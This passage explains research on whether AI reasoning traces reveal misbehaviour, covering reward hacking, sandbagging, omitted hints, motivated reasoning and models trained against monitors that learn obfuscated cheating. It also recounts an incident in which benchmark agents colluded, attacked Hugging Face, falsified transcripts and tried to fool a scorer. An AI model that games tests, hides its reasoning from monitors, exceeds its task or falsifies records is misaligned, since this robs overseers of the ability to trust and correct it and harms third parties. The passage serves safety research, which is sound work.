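Monitorability also rose with the length of the reasoning. When a model thought for longer, it wrote more that a monitor could use. Developers have good reason to shorten the reasoning because every word adds expense and delay, but doing so could make the model harder to monitor.

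OpenAI also checked whether reinforcement learning makes models harder to monitor. This might happen even if nobody grades the trace, because a model could learn to avoid lines of thought that tend to end in low rewards. In two large training runs, monitorability rose in the early steps and then changed little. But these were only two runs, and OpenAI did not rule out a decline with much more training.

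One evaluation for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability, seemed to show such a decline when its score fell late in one of the runs. Guan and colleagues later traced the fall to the noise problem in the original method. The model had almost stopped sandbagging by then, so the evaluation counted ordinary mistakes as deliberate and penalised the monitor for finding no intent behind them. Under the revised method, too few valid problems remained after about step 600 to calculate a score. The original decline is therefore not evidence that the model had learned to hide anything, but the revised result can't show that it stayed easy to monitor either.

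Another concern is that larger models may be able to work out more without writing it down, because they do more computation for each piece of text they produce. To test this, OpenAI trained a family of models whose initial training spanned a hundredfold range of computing power. It then gave them all the same reinforcement learning in mathematics, science and programming, and compared them at equal levels of ability.

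A small model that reasoned at length could roughly match a large model that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. A developer could therefore choose the smaller model and accept higher running costs and slightly weaker performance, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". The size of this tax is uncertain because the team trained each model only once and one middle-sized model did not fit the trend. The comparison also measured ability only on subjects close to those the models were trained on.

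Larger monitors generally did better, and so did monitors that reasoned for longer before giving a verdict. Longer reasoning improved a monitor's results faster when it could read the model's trace. A developer that spends more on monitoring will therefore get more for its money if it gives the monitor the trace.

OpenAI also questioned models after they had finished a task, with questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" The models wrote a new reasoning trace before they replied. Reading this second trace improved monitorability, especially when the original reasoning had been short. Reading only the reply helped less, because the models were more candid in their traces than in their replies.

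All of these results come from constructed tests, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently. The results also come from 2025 models, and newer models have become harder to monitor in this way.

### Reading the motives behind the Hugging Face break-in

Researchers outside OpenAI have also found reasoning traces useful. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, used simple monitoring of the traces to find and catalogue reward hacking in its own tests (*June–August 2025 progress report*, 2025). Its staff concluded that the models knew their users would not want them to cheat and cheated anyway.

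In the summer of 2026, METR had a much larger case to examine. OpenAI had been testing its agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified vulnerability and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released publicly.

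Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what had happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts with the original reasoning traces, and on more than 70,000 messages and files the agents exchanged.

The agents' reasoning traces show that they wanted to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. From their actions alone, they might seem to have been looking for the answers to their tasks, but within hours of the first message they had already worked out how to produce the flags without breaking into the targets. After reading a paper about ExploitGym, they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended vulnerability. Many of them could not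 use it, because an estimated 30% to 40% of the targets were impossible to break into that way.

They were mistaken about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check and would have accepted the flags they had worked out. An investigator who saw only the record of their actions would have had trouble guessing that a false belief drove so much of the effort.

METR looked more closely at 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. In their reasoning, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, 89 showed an interest in task solutions or other agents' transcripts, and 21 wanted to help their fellow agents. The main motive was learning about the scorer for about 60% and finding solutions or transcripts for about 30%, though METR warns that the two were often hard to separate. Some agents had no clear idea how the attack would help and hoped to find something useful.

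The traces also suggest that the agents had not misunderstood their instructions. Many wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One acknowledged this and then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refrained from particular steps for ethical reasons, but such concerns rarely changed what the agents did, and none of the agents tried to alert a human.

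The record of actions was less trustworthy than the reasoning in that some agents falsified it. At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in falsifying their transcripts to deceive the scorer, and about 7% of the transcripts contained false entries about the commands the agents had run. METR found that the agents had tried this only in small and obvious ways. Even so, a monitor that read only the actions would have relied on a record the agents were learning to falsify, and would have missed the plans to do so in their reasoning.

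When METR searched for agents that planned to manipulate their own reasoning traces, it found none. Its investigators were not sure why, but they suggested that the agents may have learned to ignore the possibility of a scorer reading the traces, because OpenAI tries to avoid training on them.

Even with better access, the investigation would still have had limits. The investigators could learn an agent's motive from the traces only if the agent had written it down, and some passages were too terse to understand. The traces also could not explain how training had produced agents that behaved this way, a question OpenAI and METR had left out of the investigation's scope.

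Many transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to do most of the reading, which cost about $400,000 in computing credits. The model made mistakes, and the investigators did not have time to check its classification of the motives in detail. An early search for deception missed the false entries in the transcripts.

GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying. In one case, an agent had proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and GPT-5.6 Sol's analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. GPT-4o had made a similar error in the training run when it noticed exploits and excused them. Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, which was an additional reason for concern. METR did not catch the model lying in its analysis but was not confident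 that it would have noticed a lie.

The investigators did all this reading after the attack, when they already knew something had gone wrong. As with the LIBOR traders' messages, the written record helped establish intent but did not prevent the misconduct. OpenAI maintains that the safeguards on its public products would have identified the activity as unsafe, and it plans to monitor its agents' reasoning more widely.

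## Why models write exploits down, and when they leave them out

A bank teller who plans to open a false account gains nothing by writing the plan down. A model that writes down a plan to cheat becomes more likely to cheat, because a language model chooses each piece of text in light of everything before it, including its own reasoning. Baker and colleagues imagine a model that has to make failing tests pass and can either fix the code or make the tests pass trivially. If it first writes "This seems hard, let me try to skip some of the unit tests", cheating becomes the likelier next step:

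P(cheat | trace) > P(genuine fix | trace).

Reinforcement learning can then turn such plans into a habit. Suppose the model can fix the code honestly 20% of the time, while the exploit always works. Suppose too that it cheats 90% of the time after writing a plan to cheat, and 5% of the time otherwise. Its chance of a reward is then:

- with the plan, 0.90 × 1 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.92;
- without the plan, 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.24.

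Training will therefore make such plans more common, and it won't penalize the model for admitting the cheat, because the tests don't grade the trace. Baker and colleagues also expect the plans to be readable, because a model that learned from human text will probably reason most effectively in ordinary language.

One of their training runs fits this account. They instructed a model not to edit the tests in its tasks but left it able to do so, and rewarded it whenever the tests passed. The model cheated more often as training went on, but it also became more open about what it was doing. As a result, a GPT-4o monitor that read only the trace and stayed the same throughout caught a growing share of the cheating, until its recall was close to 100%.

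A developer who asks an ordinary chat model to think aloud can't expect its reasoning to be as revealing. The reasoning is part of the model's answer, and Korbak and colleagues point out that it is under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as anything else the model writes.

### Necessity and propensity

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a trace may reveal misconduct. Some tasks are too hard for a model to complete without writing out its reasoning (necessity), and models tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't need to (propensity).

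Most current models need to write down long reasoning because of how they are built. Nearly all leading models are transformers, which process each piece of text through a fixed stack of layers. Within the stack, results pass only from earlier layers to later ones. To put a late result through the whole stack again, the model has to write something down and read it back. A long enough chain of dependent steps must therefore pass through the trace, which serves as the model's working memory. In *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Emmons, Jenner and colleagues found that traces reveal more when a model can't do the task without them.

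A model that has to write out the steps of a hard task may still not write down its motive. If it needed long reasoning to break into a server, it would have to write out much of the technical problem, but it could leave out its reason for breaking in. Korbak and colleagues accept that even on a hard task, the trace might contain only the harmless-looking part of the reasoning.

A model doesn't need written reasoning as a working memory to carry out a simple exploit. A function that always returns "true" takes one line, and the coding model that wrote "fudge" could have produced that line without comment. It disclosed the exploit only because it was inclined to write its reasoning down. The same is probably true of the two exploits behind the 95% recall figure, since ending a program early or skipping a test takes only a short command. A more elaborate exploit, such as the fake version of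 pandas, would be much harder to carry out without written planning. But simple exploits are also the most likely to work on many tasks and so to spread through a training run.

A developer can easily lose the benefit of propensity. Korbak and colleagues suggest that a model could skip the revealing parts if it is penalized for long traces, or might choose to leave them out if it knows about the monitor. They also don't know how much of the disclosure seen so far came from propensity and how much from necessity. The tendency had not disappeared by late 2026, however. In October, Rein (2026) wrote in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that recent incidents, including attacks on other companies, had left significant evidence in traces and logs.

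### Hints that models used but did not mention

In April 2025, Anthropic published *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, which tested how often a model's output mentions outside help it has used. The experiment gave Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1 multiple-choice questions with and without a planted hint, which pointed sometimes to the right answer and sometimes to a wrong one. One hint said that a Stanford professor favoured answer A, and another hid the answer in fake background data. One of the more troubling hints told the model that it had gained unauthorized access to a system, gave it the answer, and left it to decide whether to use it.

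Anthropic first checked that the hints were influencing the answers, then counted how often the models mentioned them:

| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|
| All hints | 25% | 39% |
| More troubling hints | 41% | 19% |

On average, traces that omitted the hint were substantially longer than traces that mentioned it, so the models were not leaving it out to save space.

Some of these omissions may have been innocent. A correct hint can lead a model to recheck a question and find a sound argument for the answer, and the model might then write down that argument without mentioning the hint. This explanation is less likely for Anthropic's second experiment, because every hint was wrong.

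This time the team trained Claude 3.7 Sonnet in environments with a built-in exploit. Each question came with a hint to a wrong answer, such as a piece of grading code that accepted it, and the model was rewarded for choosing that answer. It learned to choose it on more than 99% of the questions. In more than half of the environments, it mentioned the exploit less than 2% of the time, and it often invented a justification instead. In Anthropic's example, a medical question about which of four things increases the risk of cancer comes with a hint pointing to fish, and the model writes a long argument for fish without mentioning the hint.

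This seems to contradict the results of Baker and colleagues, who also rewarded a model for outcomes but found that it described its exploits very openly. The most likely explanation is that the tasks differed. Copying an answer from a hint takes one step, but a coding model had to work out how the tests ran and decide what to do about them, so it had far more opportunity to write about cheating.

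The reward calculation suggests another reason models leave exploits out. Writing down a plan to cheat increases reward only while it makes cheating more likely. Once a model cheats 99% of the time whatever it writes, writing the plan adds no reward, so training no longer favours it. Models can therefore start concealing exploits when developers reward only the task, as *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) also found.

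Models are also harder to monitor when an influence on them is implied rather than stated. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) compared explicit and implied versions of the same influence. The implied version still changed the models' behaviour, but the monitor's detection rate fell by 41 to 46 percentage points in two of the four settings and by 11 points in a third. This matters for metric gaming because real tasks rarely include an explicit hint about the exploit.

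### Whether an incomplete trace is still useful

METR replied in August 2025 that an unfaithful trace can still be informative. A monitor needs only enough evidence to predict the misconduct, and a trace can provide that even if it omits the model's real reason. In one trace from Anthropic's experiment, the model reasoned its way to the right answer, then abruptly switched to the hinted one without explaining why or mentioning the hint. A monitor could have treated that switch as suspicious.

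METR's argument is strongest for exploits that a model has to work out in writing, because the steps themselves can alert a monitor even if the model gives a false reason for them or none. Anthropic accepts much of this. Its questions weren't difficult enough to require written reasoning, and it says that a model might have to mention its true reasoning on harder tasks.

The argument is much weaker for simple exploits. A model can add an exit command without writing anything about it, and the rest of the trace may be an ordinary discussion of the code. Some simple exploits will leave an odd switch or a gap in the reasoning, but others may not.

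Many simple exploits are visible in the actions, though, so it matters less if the trace omits them. Shiromani and Richter (2026), in *A False Average*, studied 1,095 exploits on command-line coding tasks, excluding those that a command named outright. A monitor that saw only the actions caught about 77% of them, and the other 23% looked legitimate to it. If the trace also omits an exploit of that second kind, the monitor has very little evidence.

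Anthropic also found that models mentioned hints less often on harder questions. This is consistent with the necessity explanation, because a hint is as easy to copy on a hard question as on an easy one, even when the honest solution requires long reasoning. A hard task with a simple exploit is therefore difficult to monitor, since the model has more to gain by cheating and no greater need to write about how it did so.

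### When training makes traces more informative

Anthropic hoped that a model that relied more on its reasoning would also mention the hints more often. It trained Claude on difficult mathematics and programming problems, rewarding only the results. At first, the share of hints that the model mentioned rose by 63% in relative terms on one test and 41% on another. The gains soon levelled off, and even with much more training the model mentioned no more than 28% of the hints on the first test and 20% on the second.

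OpenAI saw a similar early rise in monitorability in its own training runs. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* investigates when this happens. Its researchers trained two small open models, one from Alibaba's Qwen family and one from DeepSeek, rewarding them only for correct answers in the required format. They varied the training data and measured monitorability mainly with planted hints.

The table shows the average gains in g-mean² for the two models.

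| Training data | Gain in steps 0–300 | Further gain in steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All four kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The early gains are probably a little too high, because they compare the starting model with its best score during the first 300 steps, and the best of several noisy scores tends to be inflated by chance. Even so, the choice of training data clearly mattered. Instruction-following tasks, in which the model has to satisfy explicit requirements, helped most at the start, and a broad mixture did best later. Training on science alone made the Qwen model harder to monitor on code and sandbagging tests.

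Instruction-following data also helped models that had already trained on the other subjects. With a final stage of it, the Qwen model reached a peak score of 0.64, compared with 0.54 without such data. The DeepSeek model reached 0.57, compared with 0.42.

Problem difficulty and response length during training also affected the score in experiments with the DeepSeek model on mathematics. Training on easy problems gave an average score of 0.39, while training on hard ones gave 0.21. The researchers suspect that the model solved too few hard problems for the rewards to shape its reasoning much. Doubling the limit on response length during training lowered the score from 0.36 to 0.29, although the model became slightly better at the problems. OpenAI had found that longer reasoning was easier to monitor, but it compared how long finished models thought, not the limits used in training.

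The models did not reliably become easier to monitor as they became more capable, and in some subjects they became harder to monitor. Developers therefore can't assume that a stronger model will write out its reasoning more fully.

The reason for the gains makes them less reassuring. As monitorability rose, the models' responses became more predictable and the models paid more attention to the question, but not to the trace when they wrote the answer. Since the hints were in the question, a model that attended to it more closely might mention them more often without disclosing more about anything else. The researchers warn of a "false sense of monitorability", in which a trace looks faithful but contributed little to the answer.

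The study tested whether the gains were real by changing the conclusion of a reasoning trace to see whether the answer changed with it. For the Qwen model, the results largely agreed with the monitorability scores, which suggests that the gains were partly real, but the agreement was less consistent for the DeepSeek model. Both models are very small by current standards, and most of the tests involved hints, so the study is only indirect evidence about large models that game their tests.

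### Exploits presented as legitimate

Some models mention an exploit in the trace but argue that it is acceptable, like the DeepSeek model that submitted invented accuracy figures, citing "time constraints". Psychologists use the term motivated reasoning for reasoning toward a conclusion the reasoner already wants. Howe and Carroll (2025) showed in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* that reinforcement learning can produce motivated reasoning in models even when training puts no pressure on the content of the trace.

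Researchers rewarded a small Llama model for one kind of behaviour, such as answering harmful requests or choosing an immediate payoff over a larger one later. They then gave it written principles that required the opposite. As training went on, the model followed the principles less and increasingly reinterpreted them to justify what it had learned to do. In one trace, it concluded that a racist essay would benefit society by making people angry and so raising awareness of racism.

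Howe and Carroll used the original Llama model as a monitor. In a growing number of cases, it recognised a violation when it saw only the answer but approved the same answer after reading the trace. A more capable monitor, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, was misled far less often, by at most 2 of about 60 traces. That is only partly reassuring, because developers often use small monitors to save time and money.

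The setup may have encouraged excuses. In the main experiments, except those on harmful requests, the prompt asked the model which answer it thought was correct before asking it to work through the principles. When Howe and Carroll told the model to follow the principles directly, it did so more often, but in most settings its compliance still fell during training. The training data also conflicted with the principles throughout, which Howe and Carroll consider unrealistic for a leading developer.

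The mechanism that rewards an open plan to cheat can also reward an excuse for cheating. If a model has learned to obey rules, writing that an action would break a rule makes it more likely to stop and miss the reward for breaking it. The model is therefore more likely to get the reward if it writes a reason why the rule doesn't apply. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) similarly concludes from an analysis of incentives that optimizing for reward can favour motivated reasoning even when the reward doesn't evaluate the reasoning directly.

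*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) gives this explanation some support. Its researchers took models that had been through character training, which instils rules of conduct, and rewarded them for answering harmful requests. The models argued that their rules didn't cover the requests, while the comparison model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, often gave no justification. After training that rewarded exploits, the character-trained models still gamed a separate set of tasks only about half as often as gpt-oss-20b, but their rule-breaking may have become harder to monitor.

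Even when an agent makes an excuse for breaking a rule, its reasoning can give a monitor plenty of evidence. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) tested agents on realistic office work with written rules. In 87 of 98 violations its researchers examined, the agent had written the rule down in its reasoning before breaking it. Agents most often overrode the rule for the sake of the user's goal. When they found the normal route blocked, they often turned to a procedure meant for exceptional cases. One agent noted that the procedure was for resending payments that a bank had returned, but used it anyway.

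In *Trilemma* (2026), a study of agents that had to balance honesty against confidentiality and finishing the task, one agent acknowledged that a statement was false and later in the same trace concluded that "it's not a lie". In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), coding agents that copied a teammate's exploit often gave as their reason that the exploit had already been accepted.

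A monitor could look for this pattern, in which a model states a rule and then argues that it doesn't apply. It would raise some false alarms, because honest work also involves deciding whether a rule applies.

Excuses are most dangerous when the actions also look innocent. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026, *Science News*) describes research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue. Shiromani and Richter found this with exploits that an action-only monitor had missed. A monitor that also read the original reasoning caught about 95% of them, but only 4% to 11% after another model had reworded the reasoning to sound like good-faith work. The agents in their live tests did not evade detection this way themselves. When the researchers told agents to cheat on 27 tasks, a monitor calibrated on each model's honest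 work caught all 127 exploits, 13 of them narrowly.

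## Training a model against a monitor of its reasoning

A developer whose monitor catches most exploits may want to make the monitor's verdict part of the reward. Training would then discourage cheating directly, without anyone having to fix flawed tasks one at a time. But this also puts optimization pressure on the reasoning trace, because the reward makes some traces more likely than others. A model can avoid the penalty by not cheating, or by cheating without writing about it. Google reported in October 2026 that it had accidentally applied such pressure to a model, and Baker and colleagues did so deliberately to see how a model would respond.

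### A model that could edit its own tests

The researchers used the setup in which a model had to make failing tests pass and was told not to edit the tests, but could. To count cheating without reading the trace, they undid the model's changes to the tests and ran the originals on its code. An attempt counted as cheating if the code had passed the edited tests but failed any of the original ones.

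This check misses some exploits, such as writing the expected answers into the code, so its count is a lower bound on the amount of cheating. The team looked through the model's work and found that editing the tests was the exploit it learned most easily, so the count was still good enough for comparing runs.

The monitor, GPT-4o, read only the reasoning trace. A monitor that also saw the actions could have noticed the edited test file. Leaving the actions out let the team isolate the effect of training on the reasoning.

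In the baseline run, the model earned a reward whenever the tests passed, and the monitor eventually caught nearly all of its cheating. In the second run, the model earned a reward only if the tests passed and the monitor raised no flag.

The second model wrote more honest solutions than the baseline throughout training and cheated less. But it still cheated at a substantial rate, and the monitor's recall fell to almost zero. In a typical trace, the model considers a few ways to fix the problem and names some functions it wants to double-check, then edits a test so that it always passes. Baker and colleagues call this obfuscated reward hacking, and *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* reproduces it on open models.

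Whether the second model is worse than the first depends on what the developer does with the flags. Suppose that in 100 tasks, the first model cheats on 60 and the monitor catches 58 of those, while the second cheats on 30 and the monitor catches none. A developer who ignores the flags is better off with the second model, which cheats half as often. A developer who throws out flagged work would accept two cheating solutions from the first model and 30 from the second. The developer can also learn from the first model's flags that something is wrong with the training task, and then fix it.

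Editing a test takes almost no planning, so the result may not carry over to exploits that a model has to work out in writing.

### Rejecting flagged answers instead

A developer can also leave the reward unchanged and use the monitor as a filter. The monitor reads the trace behind each answer, and if it flags the answer, the model tries again. Baker and colleagues simulated this with both models at different points in training, allowing up to 32 attempts per task.

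The filter made practically no difference to the model trained against the monitor, because that model had already learned not to trigger it. The filter made a large difference to the baseline model, which by the middle of training often failed to produce a single acceptable answer in 32 attempts. This is a drawback, but at least the developer knows that the task remains unsolved. The model trained against the monitor always produced an answer that the monitor accepted, but some of those answers were cheats.

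Early in training, the model trained against the monitor did better even in this comparison, solving more tasks honestly than the filtered baseline model and cheating no more often. About a quarter of the way through training, its rate of accepted cheating began to climb quickly, while the filtered baseline model's rate stayed low.

Using the monitor as a filter and training against it both let through the cheats that the monitor misses. Training also rewards the model for each of these cheats, so they become more common, whereas a filter doesn't change how often the model produces them.

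A developer who could predict when the model would start hiding its misbehavior would stop training just before then and keep the gains. Baker and colleagues could detect this change only because they could restore the original tests, and most real tasks have no such check.

### Why honesty comes first

An invented example shows how the same reward can favour honesty at first and concealment later. Suppose honest work passes the tests 30% of the time and the monitor never flags it. Open cheating always passes, but the monitor flags it 95% of the time. Hidden cheating passes only 90% of the time, because the model can't plan in writing, but the monitor flags it just 5% of the time. The chance of a reward is the chance of passing multiplied by the chance of not being flagged.

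| | Chance of reward without the monitor | Chance of reward with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Open cheating | 1.00 | 1.00 × 0.05 = 0.05 |
| Hidden cheating | 0.90 | 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855 |

Without the monitor, open cheating earns the most reward, so the baseline model had no reason to conceal anything. With the monitor, open cheating earns the least, and a model that only cheats openly or works honestly will learn to be honest. Hidden cheating earns nearly three times as much reward as honest work, but training can reinforce only what the model tries. If the model makes 16 attempts at each task and one attempt in 1,000 is a hidden cheat, about 98% of tasks will contain no hidden cheat to reward. Once a few hidden cheats are rewarded, they become more common, which gives training more of them to reinforce.

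The 5% of open cheats that escape the monitor are a likely starting point for concealment. They probably tend to be the ones whose traces mention the exploit most vaguely, so training that rewards them favours vaguer mentions.

Honesty would remain the best choice only if the monitor flagged more than two-thirds of hidden cheats, since 0.90 × (1 − 0.67) is about 0.30. If honest work succeeded 60% of the time, flagging a third of them would be enough. On an easy task where honest work nearly always succeeds, hidden cheating has no advantage even when the monitor is poor. This may partly explain why the model in the experiment kept solving many tasks honestly after it had learned to conceal its cheating.

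Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, calculated payoffs of this kind for a real training setup. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on programming problems with a loophole that let it overwrite the tests. The model wrote no reasoning trace, so the monitors judged its code or its internal activity, but it faced a similar choice between cheating and an honest attempt. Passing the tests was worth 3 points. With a monitor that was right 90% of the time, cheating earned an average of 0.8 points and an honest attempt about 1.25.

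Wong and colleagues created that artificial monitor by flipping 10% of the true labels at random, which left the model no pattern to exploit. Even with 30% of the labels flipped, an artificial monitor limited cheating at least as well as real monitors that were at least as accurate before training. The real monitors' mistakes followed a pattern, which the model learned. When a language model judged the code, the share of cheats followed by an explanatory passage rose from 5% to 29%, and the share that printed labelled test cases rose from 5% to 21%. The judge was slightly more likely to miss cheats with these features.

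A monitor's accuracy before training is therefore a poor predictor of its accuracy once it is part of the reward. Making the penalty larger helps only up to a point. Wong and colleagues found that small or infrequent penalties didn't stop the cheating at all, while heavy ones suppressed more of it but gave the model more reason to learn to evade the monitor. Cheating was also less common on easier problems, as the payoffs would suggest. Without any monitor, all ten runs on hard problems ended in cheating, compared with six out of ten on easy ones.

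### Three more tasks

In February 2026, a study by researchers at Qualcomm and the University of Cambridge repeated the experiment on three different tasks. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, gave each task a flawed reward and a stricter check that played no part in the reward:

- **Python.** The model wrote short programs and saw two of the three tests for each. It earned the reward by passing those two, so it could simply write in the answers they expected. The third test exposed this.
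- **Mathematics.** The model answered hard questions, but the grader accepted any negative number as well as the correct answer.
- **Formal statements.** The model translated a theorem from ordinary language into Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematics. It earned the reward if the translation compiled, even if the theorem just said "True". A separate language model judged whether the meaning had survived.

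The models were versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with about 7 billion parameters, and another Qwen2.5 model of the same size monitored them, reading the task and the trace but not the answer. The team made the exploits easy to find by first training the Python models briefly on examples of cheating code and by telling the mathematics models that negative numbers would earn higher rewards. The cheating rates therefore don't measure how often models would cheat unprompted, but the comparison between rewards is still informative.

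In the first of three main reward settings, the models earned only the flawed task reward. The second added a reward for getting past the monitor, and the third added a further reward for traces that were informative about the answer. The table shows averages over the last 100 training steps. "Honest success" is the share of answers that passed the stricter check.

| Task and reward | Cheating | Monitor accuracy | Honest success |
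|---|---|---|---|
| Python, task only | 96% | 92% | 3% |
| Python, with monitor | 72% | 28% | 25% |
| Python, with monitor and informative traces | 12% | 89% | 71% |
| Mathematics, task only | 99% | 32% | 1% |
| Mathematics, with monitor | 97% | 6% | 1% |
| Mathematics, with monitor and informative traces | 1% | 94% | 19% |
| Lean, task only | 85% | 16% | 14% |
| Lean, with monitor | 98% | 1% | 1% |
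| Lean, with monitor and informative traces | 26% | 51% | 23% |

On Python, adding the monitor to the reward produced the same two phases Baker and colleagues saw. The model cheated less for about the first 400 of 1,500 steps, then learned to evade the monitor with misleading traces and went back to cheating. Even at the end, it cheated less and more often succeeded without cheating than the model trained only on the task reward.

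The other two tasks did not show this benefit. The monitor barely reduced cheating on mathematics, and on Lean the model cheated more with the monitor than without it. A repeat of the Lean experiment with Google's Gemma-4-12B-IT gave similar results, with cheating at 83% under the task reward alone and 98% with the monitor. Developers therefore cannot count on the improvement that Baker and colleagues found.

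The monitor's accuracy of 1% was far worse than guessing because it had come to approve nearly everything in a run that consisted almost entirely of cheating.

### Concealment without a monitor

The monitor also did badly on mathematics and Lean when the reward did not depend on it. The traces read like genuine work and included correct intermediate steps, but the model then gave an answer that exploited the flaw. Neither exploit needs planning, since a minus sign or the word "True" is enough. Training gave the model no incentive to drop the ordinary reasoning before the exploit, so that was what the monitor saw.

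The Python traces seem more candid, since the monitor was 92% accurate on them under the task reward alone, but part of that accuracy may come from the monitor's instructions. These were to count a trace as cheating if it didn't outline a detailed general solution. Anwar and colleagues also had a language model score the traces for coverage, or completeness, and the Python ones got only 0.8 out of 4. The monitor may often have been right because the traces lacked detail, even though the model hadn't admitted to cheating.

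*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* gives independent evidence that a flawed task reward is enough to make cheating harder to detect from a model's reasoning. The researchers trained three open models on three tasks, with no monitor in the reward, and afterwards a monitor flagged only 18% of the cheating on average. In one task, the instructions set a word limit but the reward went to answers that exceeded it. The models wrote up to three times the limit, while their reasoning traces mostly discussed how to stay within it.

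Such concealment makes the effect of a monitor harder to measure. A trace that conceals an exploit after training against a monitor might have concealed it anyway, so measuring the monitor's effect requires a comparison with a run that lacked it. On mathematics, accuracy was already only 32% without the monitor in the reward and fell to 6% with it, so most of the damage had another cause.

On mathematics, adding the monitor to the reward raised the coverage scores from 2.1 to 3.3, and the traces remained almost perfectly legible. The model's reasoning became fuller and more readable while the monitor was losing its ability to detect the cheating, so a developer who checked only the quality of the traces would have thought they were improving.

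### Rewarding informative traces

The third reward setting is meant to discourage hidden cheating by rewarding the model for reasoning traces that help predict its answers. A model that wrote an honest-looking derivation and then answered with an unrelated negative number would receive little reward.

The underlying quantity is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let *x* be the task, *z* the trace, *o* the model's output and *v* whether the output cheats. Anwar and colleagues show that the information a trace carries about the output has two parts:

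I(*o*; *z* | *x*) = I(*v*; *z* | *x*) + I(*o*; *z* | *v*, *x*).

The first part is information about whether the model cheated. The second is information about everything else in the output, such as how it named its variables. Only the first helps a monitor look for cheating, and it limits how much the trace can help:

gain in accuracy from reading the trace ≤ √(2 × I(*v*; *z* | *x*)).

If the trace carries 0.02 nats of information about cheating (a nat is about 1.44 bits), even a perfect monitor that reads it can gain at most √0.04, or 20 percentage points, over one that sees only the task. If the trace carries no information about cheating, reading it gives no gain. A real monitor may fall short of the limit because it can't interpret the trace or misjudges what counts as cheating.

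Rewarding the first part directly would require someone to label which outputs cheat. The team rewarded the total instead, which needs no labels. The model makes 16 attempts at each task, and each attempt receives a score:

score = log P(*o* | *z*, *x*) − log (average of P(*o* | *z*ₖ, *x*) over all 16 traces).

If an answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and an average probability of 0.1 across all the traces, the score is log 8, or about 2.1. If the answer is equally likely after every trace, the score is zero, because its own trace did not raise its probability. The team also divided the score by the length of the output and capped it.

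With this reward added to the payoff example, a trace that reveals the exploit triggers the monitor, and one that hides it loses the reward for being informative, so honest work can become the best choice again. The results largely fit this reasoning. Cheating fell to 12% on Python and 1% on mathematics, and the monitor recovered most of its accuracy. On Lean, the improvement was smaller, with cheating at 26% and the monitor right only half the time.

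Models trained with this method succeeded honestly less often than models trained on the stricter check itself, which a developer normally wouldn't have. Their honest success rates were 71% on Python tasks, 19% on mathematics questions and 23% on Lean statements, compared with 78%, 24% and 34% for the models trained on the stricter check.

A model could also try to earn the new reward just by copying its answer into the trace. On Lean, 53% of traces contained the complete answer, but removing the copied passages barely changed the monitor's accuracy.

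Private codes are a more serious possibility. The score depends on how well the model itself can predict the answer from the trace, so a code that only the model can decode would do as well as plain English. Anwar and colleagues looked for such codes in a separate arithmetic task, where they rewarded a small model for getting the right answer while leading the monitor to predict a wrong one. Without the reward for informative traces, the model left out steps in its working, and its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to almost 60%.

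With that reward added, the model stopped trying to fool the monitor in one of five runs. In three others, it partly succeeded at both fooling the monitor and getting the arithmetic right, sometimes by writing mistakes into the trace and ignoring them in the answer. In the last, it wrote reasoning that the monitor couldn't decode, but it failed the arithmetic. Small models seem bad at this kind of encoding, but larger ones may be better at it.

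The reward may also help after a model has learned to evade a monitor. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) took such a model and raised recall from 1.4% to between 37% and 55% with further training of this kind.

### The same reading at very different cheating rates

In one variation on the mathematics experiment, a Llama model monitored the reasoning, and its instructions described the negative-number exploit. The three training runs differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training. In two runs, the model stayed mostly honest. In the third, it learned to evade the monitor and cheated on nearly every question.

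In that experiment, the stricter check showed which run had gone wrong. In *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, Zhou and Tao (2026) asked whether the monitor's own score could have shown it. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on Python problems with one visible test and two hidden ones.

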